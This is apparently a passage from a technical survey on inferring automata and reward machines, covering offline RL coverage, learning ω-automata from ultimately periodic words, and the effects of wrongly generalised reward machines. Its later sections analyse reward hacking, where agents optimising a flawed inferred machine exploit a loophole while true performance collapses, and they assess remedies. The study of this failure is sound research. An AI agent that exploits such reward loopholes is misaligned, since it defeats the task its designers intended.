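Many traces come from an agent that has finished acting, so a learner cannot request the ones that would distinguish the remaining candidate automata. Deb, Cipollone and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes*, study this case for environments in which observations and rewards depend on the past through a hidden finite automaton. Their guarantee depends on two properties of the policy that collected the data.

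The first requirement is a finite coverage coefficient. Each combination of step, automaton state, action and resulting observation has one probability under the best policy and another under the collecting policy. The coefficient is the largest ratio of the first probability to the second. If the best policy always begins by entering the office and the collecting policy does so in 2% of attempts, the coefficient is at least 50. If the collecting policy never does so, the coefficient is infinite and the guarantee does not apply.

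The collecting policy must also make the automaton's states distinguishable. If the agent fetches coffee and then always goes home, it never earns a reward, so its traces don't distinguish the state with coffee from the state without it. If it goes to the office half the time, the probability of a later reward differs by 0.5 between the two states. The number of attempts that suffices grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient and to 1/μ², where μ is the smallest such difference between any two states. Going to the office in only 5% of attempts instead of half would therefore multiply that number by 100.

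Deb and colleagues include among their test environments a corridor that ends in a junction, where an observation at the start shows which way the goal lies. The state-merging toolkit FlexFringe produced an automaton with 29 states, and its best policy earned 0 of 4 possible points. Deb and colleagues' method, which tests whether histories differ in simple patterns such as "a reward follows a move north", produced 18 states and earned all 4 points.

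Traces that cover the best policy are not enough to identify the task. If coffee really is necessary and the collecting agent always took the best route, the coefficient is 1, and a learner that sticks to recorded behaviour will do well. The learner can go wrong if it extrapolates from the record to the trace o, as the two-state machine does. Wu and colleagues therefore require a correct machine to give the right reward after every history that can occur, even if the record does not contain it.

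The PAC bounds for random samples limit a machine's error only on traces from the policy that collected the sample. For another policy, the error can be larger by a factor of up to

C = max P_new(trace) / P_old(trace),

where the maximum runs over all traces. If the collecting agent entered the office without coffee in 1% of attempts, there is a 37% chance that 100 recorded attempts include no such failure. The two-state machine then fits the record and is wrong in only 1% of the collecting agent's attempts. But an agent trained on this machine takes the shortest way to the office, so if that way misses the coffee machine, the predicted reward is wrong in every attempt.

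## Tasks that never end: learning from repeating infinite words

In every task so far, the agent succeeds at some point. A robot told to keep an office supplied with coffee has no such point, because it should keep delivering for as long as it runs. Researchers who verify systems meant to run indefinitely describe such tasks as sets of infinite words, which are infinite sequences of events.

A run on an infinite word has no last state, so an automaton has to accept or reject the word by what happens infinitely often. Büchi introduced such automata in the 1960s (Casares, 2025, *Transition-based vs stated-based acceptance for automata over infinite words*). In a Büchi automaton some transitions are marked, and the automaton accepts a word if it uses marked transitions infinitely often. The task "visit the office infinitely often" needs only one state, with an unmarked loop on c and a marked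 loop on o. Most of the older literature marks states instead, and this task then needs two states.

The supply task requires infinitely many c's and infinitely many o's, which guarantees infinitely many deliveries. Two states are enough, one for when the last event was a c and one for when it was an o, with the transitions between them marked.

Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some tasks, such as "from some point on, never enter the office". Parity automata can express these too. They assign a number to every transition and accept an infinite word if the smallest number that appears infinitely often is even. The ω-regular languages are the sets of infinite words that deterministic parity automata recognise.

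No finite trace can confirm or refute that the agent visits the office infinitely often, because after any such trace the agent could keep returning or never visit again. A sample of labelled finite traces therefore provides no information about this task.

### Words that repeat

A learner therefore needs labelled infinite words, and these must have a finite description. Ultimately periodic words do. They consist of a finite start u followed by a non-empty loop v that repeats forever, written uv^ω. For example, c(co)^ω is one extra coffee followed by endless deliveries. The same word can have several descriptions, since (co)^ω, (coco)^ω and c(oc)^ω are all cocococo…

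These words are enough to identify a task. If two ω-regular languages contain the same ultimately periodic words, they are equal, a result that goes back to Büchi. A proof in Schewe (2010), in *Minimisation of Deterministic Parity and Büchi Automata*, shows why:

1. Suppose two deterministic parity automata disagree about some infinite word. Run them on it in parallel and record the pair of states they are in after each event.
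2. There are finitely many pairs, so after some point only pairs that recur forever appear.
3. Cut out a stretch that begins and ends at the same pair and includes, for each automaton, the smallest number that recurs forever.
4. Repeat this stretch forever. Each automaton has the same smallest recurring number as before, so they disagree about the repeating word too.

If both automata have at most n states, there are at most n² pairs of states, so some word with a start of at most n² − 1 events and a loop of at most 2n² events separates them. A finite sample is therefore enough when the number of states is limited, as it was for finite traces.

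The theorem needs both languages to be ω-regular. Suppose a task accepts only the word co cco ccco…, in which the agent takes one more coffee before each delivery than before the last. This word never becomes periodic, so the task rejects every ultimately periodic word, just as an impossible task, which accepts no words, does.

### Seven tasks that fit three words

Suppose (co)^ω is positive and c^ω and o^ω are negative. No one-state Büchi automaton fits. If it marks the c loop it accepts c^ω, if it marks the o loop it accepts o^ω, and if it marks neither it rejects (co)^ω. There are 256 two-state Büchi automata over two events, and 16 of them fit. They recognise seven different languages, which four further words tell apart:

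| Task | (coo)^ω | (cco)^ω | oc^ω | co^ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinitely many c's and infinitely many o's (the true task) | yes | yes | no | no |
| at least one o, and infinitely many c's | yes | yes | yes | no |
| at least one c, and infinitely many o's | yes | yes | no | yes |
| infinitely often, an odd number of o's between two c's | no | yes | no | no |
| infinitely often, an odd number of c's between two o's | yes | no | no | no |
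| infinitely many c's that come after an odd number of o's in total | no | yes | yes | no |
| infinitely many o's that come after an odd number of c's in total | yes | no | no | yes |

An agent trained on the third task could fetch one coffee and then step in and out of the office forever. If the automaton can have at most two states, labels for all seven words rule out every task except the true one. Without that limit, any finite set of labeled repeating words fits infinitely many tasks, as with finite traces.

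### One class of histories, two states

The Myhill–Nerode rule of one state per class of equivalent histories can fail for infinite words. After any history, the supply task accepts the same continuations, namely those with infinitely many c's and infinitely many o's, so all histories are in one class. Yet a parity automaton for the task needs two states. With one state, the numbers on its two loops would both have to be odd to reject c^ω and o^ω, but the smaller would have to be even to accept (co)^ω.

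The smallest automaton is not unique either. Six of the 16 automata above recognise the supply task. The robot can start in either state, and the marks can be on the transition caused by an o, the one caused by a c, or both.

Minimising a DFA is easy once we have one, but Schewe proves that minimising a deterministic Büchi or parity automaton is NP-complete. The proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which is to find the smallest set of vertices in a graph that touches every edge. Imagine a building in which each vertex is a room and each edge a door. The task accepts walks that keep changing rooms forever, though the robot may wait in a room for a while. It also accepts a walk that ends with a stop signal if the next event names the room the robot is in. This forces three kinds of state:

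- Every room needs a rejecting state, because a robot that waits there forever fails.
- Every room needs a state for after the stop signal, to remember which room it was.
- For every door, at least one of the two rooms needs an extra accepting state, because going back and forth through that door forever is a success.

The rooms with an extra state form a vertex cover. If there are n rooms and the smallest vertex cover contains k of them, the smallest automaton has 2n + k states. For three rooms that are all connected to each other, k is 2, so the smallest automaton has 8 states.

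This argument depends on marking states. It was unclear whether marking transitions instead would make minimisation easy, until *Characterizing the Polynomial-Time Minimizable ω-Automata* (2025) proved that minimising deterministic automata is still NP-hard in that case.

### Growing an automaton

State merging starts from a prefix tree, and the tree for even one infinite word is infinite. The test for a bad merge also fails, because it depends on finding a positive and a negative trace that end in the same state, and infinite words have no end. Bohn and Löding (2021) solve both problems with the Sprout algorithm in *Constructing deterministic ω-automata from examples by an extension of the RPNI algorithm*.

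Sprout starts with one state and no transitions. It finds the shortest prefix of a positive word that needs a missing transition, then tries the existing states as that transition's target, oldest first. It keeps the first target that passes a test, and creates a new state if none does. In the main part of the test for Büchi automata, Sprout marks every transition except those that a negative word repeats forever, which may not be marked. The test fails if a positive word then repeats only unmarked transitions forever.

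Here is the run on a sample in which (co)^ω and (coo)^ω are positive and c^ω and o^ω are negative:

| Missing transition | Target tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| from *start* on c | *start* | succeeds |
| from *start* on o | *start* | fails, because (co)^ω would repeat only loops that c^ω or o^ω also repeats |
| from *start* on o | a new state, *office* | succeeds |
| from *office* on c | *start* | succeeds |
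| from *office* on o | *start* | fails, because (coo)^ω would repeat only transitions that c^ω or o^ω also repeats |
| from *office* on o | *office* | succeeds |

The marks end up on the two transitions between the states, which gives the supply task. Five of the seven tasks in the earlier table fit this sample, and as with RPNI, the order of the attempts determines which one the algorithm returns.

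Sprout cannot learn every ω-regular language. In the office setting, Bohn and Löding's counterexample is "infinitely often four coffees in a row, or infinitely often four office visits in a row". Sprout builds a chain of states, each with a loop on one event and a step forward on the other. A transition back to an earlier state would close a cycle. The agent could go round this cycle with at most three equal events in a row, or it could take every loop four times on the way. Both words repeat the same transitions, but only the second satisfies the task. Every such transition therefore fails the test, and Sprout extends the chain until it reaches a length limit. It then memorises the remaining positive words by adding loops that accept only those words.

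### Which tasks a small sample can settle

In *Polynomial Identification of ω-Automata*, Angluin, Fisman and Shoval (2022) prove that characteristic samples of polynomial size exist for languages whose automaton has exactly one state per class of histories. A program can compute these samples in polynomial time, and can check whether a given deterministic automaton recognises such a language. For nondeterministic automata, they prove that polynomial samples are not enough.

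The task "visit the office infinitely often, and never without a fresh coffee" qualifies. Its classes are empty-handed, holding a coffee and failed, and a Büchi automaton with these three states recognises it. The supply task does not qualify. Angluin and colleagues put acceptance on states, so an automaton with a single state accepts either everything or nothing. This excludes even "visit the office infinitely often", which has only one class.

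Sprout has the same guarantee but puts acceptance on transitions, so it covers more tasks. It can also use a generalised Büchi condition, which has several sets of marked transitions and requires a run to take transitions from each set infinitely often. The supply task then needs only one state, with the c transition in one set and the o transition in the other.

In *Constructing Deterministic Parity Automata from Positive and Negative Examples* (2023), Bohn and Löding gave the first polynomial-time algorithm that eventually learns a deterministic automaton for every ω-regular language. The samples it needs may be very large, however, and the known polynomial bound on their size covers only languages whose automaton has at most a fixed number of states per class.

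Tasks unaffected by any finite beginning, like the supply task, have a single class, so such a limit leaves only finitely many of them. Löding and Walukiewicz (2025), in *Minimal History-Deterministic Co-Büchi Automata*, gave the first efficient learner that handles an infinite family of these tasks. A co-Büchi automaton accepts if it uses marked transitions only finitely often. It is history-deterministic if a rule can choose correctly among its possible next states using only the events so far.

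Suppose a robot must eventually stop using at least one of a building's k coffee machines for good. The smallest automaton of this kind has k states, each representing a guess about which machine the robot has given up. If the robot uses that machine again, the automaton takes a marked transition to another guess. It is correct to always choose the machine that has gone unused the longest as the next guess. With two events in place of the machines, this task is the opposite of the supply task, so a learner can swap the positive and negative labels and infer an automaton for failing the supply task.

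The algorithm runs in polynomial time and needs samples of polynomial size, but only for co-Büchi languages. *Saturation Problems for Families of Automata* (Bohn, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers all ω-regular languages, with a learner that returns a family of DFAs instead of a single automaton. One machine reads the start u, and each of its states has its own DFA that reads the loop v. Such a family could be inconsistent if it accepts (co)^ω when the loop is written as co but rejects it when the loop is written as coco. The paper gives a polynomial-time test for such inconsistencies, where the best earlier method needed exponential time in the worst case. If the inferred family fails this test, the learner returns one that accepts only the positive examples.

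"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the size of the smallest suitable family, which can be exponentially larger or smaller than the smallest deterministic parity automaton for the same task. The result therefore leaves open whether polynomial samples are enough to learn parity automata in general.

A lack of unique smallest automata has been one of the main obstacles to learning from infinite words. Casares, Löding and Walukiewicz (2026), in *Layered automata*, define a new type of automaton for which every ω-regular language has a unique smallest one. It never has more states than the language's smallest deterministic parity automaton, and it can be computed in polynomial time from any deterministic parity automaton for the language. They leave learning these automata from examples to future work.

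### Where repeating words come from

No one can record an infinite word in full, but for some agents we can work out the rest. Suppose a robot moves on a grid of 16 squares, its actions always have the same results, and its controller has two memory states and no randomness. There are 32 combinations of square and memory state, so one must recur within 32 steps, and from then on the robot repeats itself forever. Someone who can see the controller's memory can stop recording at that point and write down u, the events before the loop, and v, the events in it. A recording of the events alone is not enough, because a robot that has delivered coffee fifty times may be programmed to stop after the fifty-first.

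If the robot slips at random, its events almost certainly never settle into a loop. Michaliszyn and Otop (2019) point out in *Approximate Learning of Limit-Average Automata* that there are only countably many ultimately periodic words, so an infinite sequence of random events is one of them with probability zero. They study automata that assign each infinite word the long-run average of the weights on its transitions. As an alternative to repeating words, they label a finite trace with the expected value over its random continuations, which one can estimate by running the system many times.

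This kind of label doesn't help with the supply task. If every event is equally likely to be c or o, each of the seven tasks in the table succeeds with probability 1 after every finite trace, so all seven give every trace the same label.

The reward signal cannot label repeating words either, since it arrives after finitely many events. A designer could reward the agent each time it uses a marked transition, but that requires already knowing the automaton. The most plausible source of labels is a person who reads a description of the loop, such as "fetch one coffee, then step in and out of the office forever", and judges whether it is acceptable. This is easy for short loops and requires no knowledge of automata. But someone still has to establish that the robot would keep repeating the loop, which a video of its first hour cannot show.

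## What an agent does with a wrongly generalised automaton

People often infer an automaton to use in place of the true reward, for example to train an agent in a simulator or on a new map. If an agent trains only on the inferred automaton, how badly it performs depends on which traces the automaton gets wrong and on the layout of the map.

### The loophole

A corridor has eight squares, with the coffee machine at one end and the office at the other. The agent starts four steps from the coffee machine and three from the office. Fetching a coffee and delivering it takes 4 + 7 = 11 steps. Entering the office, stepping out and entering again takes 3 + 2 = 5 steps. The episode ends when the agent receives the reward, and the discount factor is again 0.9.

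If the machine treats an early office visit as coffee, it rewards both the double office visit and the errand. With a discount factor of 0.9, the double visit is worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 and the errand 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31, so the agent never fetches coffee and earns nothing on the true task. The agent makes the same choice with a discount factor of 0.99, where the values are 0.95 and 0.90. A larger reward doesn't change this because it multiplies both values equally.

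The other objectives that fit the coffee sample give these results in the same corridor:

| Inferred objective | Agent's plan | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early office visit counts as coffee (three of the six) | oo | 0.59 | 0 |
| Second coffee earns the reward | cc | 0.53 | 0 |
| Second coffee cancels the first | co | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| The true task | co | 0.31 | 0.31 |

An agent trained on one of the six machines, chosen at random, would have an expected true value of about 0.10. All four harmful machines predict a return above 0.31, the maximum possible in the true task, so someone who compared the machines by predicted return would prefer the harmful ones.

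### Detours and refusals

The automaton in which a second coffee cancels the first does no harm in that corridor, but it does on a row of four squares that holds the start, two coffee machines and the office, in that order. Under the true task, the agent walks straight through, with the trace cco, and earns a reward worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. Under the inferred automaton, walking straight through would cancel the order at the second coffee machine. The agent's best plan is to step onto the first coffee machine, back to the start, onto the first machine again, and then across the second one into the office. Both automata reward the resulting trace, ccco, but the plan takes five steps, so its value is only 0.59, about a fifth less.

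Now suppose each coffee machine works only once. The agent has to cross both to reach the office, so it always arrives with a cancelled order and the inferred automaton never rewards it. If each step carries even a small penalty, the agent's best plan under this automaton is to stay where it is, even though it could finish the actual task in three steps.

### How optimisation enlarges a rare fault

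Suppose the traces come from a worker who nearly always fetches coffee and makes the double office visit in only one of every 200 attempts. A record of 100 attempts then has a 61% chance of containing no double visit. A machine with the loophole can fit such a record while being wrong about only 0.5% of the worker's attempts.

An agent that starts with the worker's habits and then improves its predicted return does not keep this proportion. One simple model of improvement multiplies the probability of each plan by e^(βV), where V is the plan's predicted value and β measures how hard the agent optimises. With just the errand and the double visit to choose from, the numbers are:

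| β | Attempts that use the loophole | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 56% | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 95% | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 99.7% | 0.59 | 0.001 |

The predicted value rises at every stage while the true value falls. Mild optimisation barely lowers the true value here, and most of the drop occurs between β = 10 and β = 30.

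Having more plans to choose from makes this worse. If an agent has 1,000 equally long plans, only one of which works, and the machine wrongly rewards ten others, the machine classifies 99% of the plans correctly. But the eleven rewarded plans look equally good, and an agent that picks one at random has a 10 in 11 chance of picking a faulty one.

A short inequality explains why the overall error rate is such a poor guide. As before, V_M is a plan's value under the inferred machine, V_T is its true value, and π is the plan the agent chooses. Let π* be the truly best plan. Since V_M(π) ≥ V_M(π*),

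V_T(π*) − V_T(π) ≤ [V_M(π) − V_T(π)] + [V_T(π*) − V_M(π*)].

The right-hand side depends only on the machine's errors on two plans. The first bracket is how much the machine overrates the chosen plan, which is the loophole. The second is how much it underrates the best plan, which is the cancelled coffee. If both are zero, the agent loses nothing, even if the machine is wrong about every other plan.

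### Wrong machines in published experiments

There is little evidence about how agents behave when they act on a wrong machine without any correction. In most experiments on learning reward machines, the agent keeps seeing the true reward, so a harmful error soon leads it to learn a new machine. The closest case is the table-setting robot that followed only the most probable formula and broke an ordering rule in 8 of 20 runs.

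In *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, Hyde and Santos (2024) infer reward machines without an event detector. Their program looks for individual moves in the grid that must change the machine's state to explain the rewards. Performance varied widely in the first 20,000 episodes, which they attribute to machines that had learned the wrong pattern. These machines performed so badly that the agent quickly revealed they were wrong.

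In one task the agent had to collect coffee and mail in either order and then go to the office. Some of the ten trials ended with a machine that recognised only one order and had fewer states than the true one. This machine under-generalises, because it gives no reward for the other order. The agent still behaved optimally, presumably because one order was enough on that map. Hyde and Santos also found that an agent with no memory did as well as the others on the plain coffee task, because the shortest path to the office passed the coffee machine. On such a map, an agent would do equally well with a learned machine that ignores coffee.

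*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) studies agents whose sensors sometimes report events that did not happen. The agent receives a small extra reward whenever it moves closer to the reward machine's accepting state. This encourages the agent to follow the machine even when the machine is wrong, and so to produce traces that contradict it. Without the extra rewards, agents needed substantially more episodes to do well and did worse at the end of training. The extra rewards helped only because the true outcome of each episode was available to refute a wrong machine.

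Other errors produce machines that are too large. In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2023) tested several learners on a crafting task whose smallest machine has 4 states and 3 edges. DeepSynth, which looks for a machine that predicts the next event, returned machines with 13.4 states and 93.2 edges on average. Events in that world can occur at any time, so DeepSynth had fitted chance patterns in the recorded traces. They also warn that learners of minimal machines may over-generalise in other domains.

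The error can also come from the detector. If the agent believes the office is one door further along than it is, it receives its reward on a square where it thinks nothing happens. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (2022) points out that there may be no reward machine that fits such a record, and that the search can then keep adding states indefinitely.

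The published cases are mostly small grid worlds. Errors that don't lower the agent's score, like the missing order in the coffee-and-mail task, are probably more common than these cases suggest.

### Whether high reward shows that the agent tracks the state

A trained policy can also be a neural network that contains no explicit automaton. A high reward does not by itself show that such a policy keeps track of the task's state. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested whether high-reward policies do so, using automata known to the experimenter but not to the agent.

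In each training episode, a sequence of 4 to 32 symbols drives a hidden DFA. At each step the agent chooses the symbol with probability one half, and otherwise the program draws one at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state. It receives a reward of 1 at the end if the final state accepts. The best possible success rate can be computed backwards from the end. With r steps left in state q, it is

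V(q, r) = ½ · max V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + ½ · average V(δ(q, a), r − 1),

where the maximum and the average run over the symbols a, and V(q, 0) is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the rest.

One task, parity, accepts if the number of 1s is even. An agent that controls the last step can always make the number even, and otherwise it succeeds half the time, so the best possible success rate is 75%. Random play succeeds 50% of the time. Allchin divides by the best possible rate, which gives random play a score of 0.67.

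A second measurement uses a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the true state from the network's internal activity. The probe scores 0 if it does no better than always naming the most common state, and 1 if it is perfect. As a control, Allchin trained the same kind of network directly on the states. It reached 100% accuracy, even on sequences four times as long as those in training, so a low probe score after reward training reflects a failure to learn, not a lack of capacity.

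The main experiment used 153 random automata with 3 to 7 states and five training runs for each. It separated out the permutation automata, in which no symbol ever leads two different states to the same state. (The coffee task is not one, because c leads both *start* and *holding* to *holding*.)

| Type of automaton | Number | Probe score below 0.5 | State readable, reward below 0.85 | State readable, reward at least 0.85 |
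|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

Agents rarely earned high reward without tracking the automaton's state. Of the 106 automata with a low probe score, only 2 had a reward score of 0.85 or more, and their median reward score was 0.48. Those 2 were among 28 automata on which agents reached 0.85, so high reward was good evidence of state tracking in this set, though not proof. Low reward was less informative, because on 21 automata the agent tracked the state and still played poorly.

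Allchin proposes a reason why permutation automata are hard. In the parity task, a single random symbol after the agent's choice makes an even and an odd count equally likely, so the final reward contains no information about that choice. This argument applies to an agent that has not yet learned to react to later symbols, and Allchin does not present it as a proof that learning must fail. The amount of training can also matter. On a task that accepts binary numbers divisible by three, a weak learning algorithm scored 0.51, close to random play, but 0.95 after five times as much training. The extra training made no difference on parity.

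Permutation automata occur in practice. Allchin used RPNI to recover a 20-state one from a program that checks barcode numbers, and the probe on the trained agent stayed at chance. But none of seven automata inferred from real process logs, such as loan applications and hospital billing, was a permutation automaton, and agents learned all seven. Most task automata probably resemble these seven, since steps such as "the coffee has been delivered" erase earlier differences.

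The rewards in these experiments always came from the true automaton. A network trained on the loophole machine could track that machine's states perfectly and score close to 1 against it, so nobody could tell from such a score that the machine is wrong.

### What each remedy fixes

The four main remedies differ in which errors they find. The table applies them to the loophole and to the machine in which a second coffee cancels the first.

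| Remedy | Loophole | Cancelled coffee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run targeted traces | finds it with oo | finds it with cco | deliberate failures, and a source of labels |
| Have a person read the machine | visible as one transition | visible as one transition | machine must be small, with meaningful events |
| Follow only plans that every candidate rewards | avoids it | avoids it if such a plan exists | longer routes, or no plan at all |
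| Keep access to the true reward | finds it at the first attempt | rarely finds it | a reward for every attempt, and relearning |

In the eight-square corridor, oo takes 5 steps to run and cco takes 13. The sixth step of the second run already shows that cc earns nothing. Two objectives then remain, the true task and the one in which a second coffee cancels the first, and co is the best plan for both. Shehab and colleagues suggest stopping early when the remaining candidates are policy-equivalent, which would save the last seven steps. But the two objectives lead to different plans on the row with two coffee machines, so stopping early is safe only if the agent stays in the corridor.

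Someone also has to label the targeted traces. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* discusses a method by Gaon and Brafman in which the learning agent labels these traces itself, and warns that the agent may guess wrongly about traces it has never seen. If the agent has never tried cco and guesses that cco earns nothing, the guess causes the cancelled-coffee error.

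A person can check the machine by reading it, without any attempts at the task. A three-state machine over two events has six transitions, so they can judge whether each one makes sense. Hyde and Santos argue that minimal machines suit this purpose because a reader can understand the task without knowing the details of the grid. Checking DeepSynth's 93 edges would be much harder. Even a small machine can be misleading. The block-stacking machine, for example, uses one state for both success and failure.

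A less demanding check uses a single number. In *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020), an expert states a return that the agent should be able to reach, and the agent goes back to exploring if the best plan under the inferred machine has a lower predicted return. This would catch the machine that rejects the three-step delivery, where the predicted return is 0 but 0.73 is possible. It would miss the loophole, where the predicted return is 0.59 but the true task allows 0.31.

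An agent that only follows plans rewarded by every candidate automaton would choose co in the corridor. If an early office visit actually counted as coffee, the agent would get a value of 0.31 instead of the available 0.59. On the row with two single-use coffee machines, no plan satisfies every candidate, so such an agent has no reason to leave the start. Planning with probabilities over the candidates makes the agent less cautious, but it may then choose the loophole.

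An agent that still receives the true reward discovers the loophole as soon as it uses it, after one failed attempt. Each correction then takes time. In Hyde and Santos's experiments, solving for new machines took from 0.1 seconds in total on the coffee task to about 12,000 seconds on a task of visiting four rooms in order. Parać and colleagues' 2024 method discards the agent's policy with every new machine, and in the noisiest coffee-and-mail setting, many agents relearned so late that they finished training with poor results.

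To reduce this burden, Xu and colleagues carry over the agent's estimates for states that behave identically in the old and new machines, and they collect contradictions for a fixed number of episodes before inferring again. In their driving task that number was 100, so the agent could continue for up to 99 episodes with a machine that a trace had already contradicted.

The agent rarely discovers the cancelled coffee from true rewards, so adding targeted traces helps. One deliberate run of cco answers a question that the agent's own attempts might not answer in millions of episodes.
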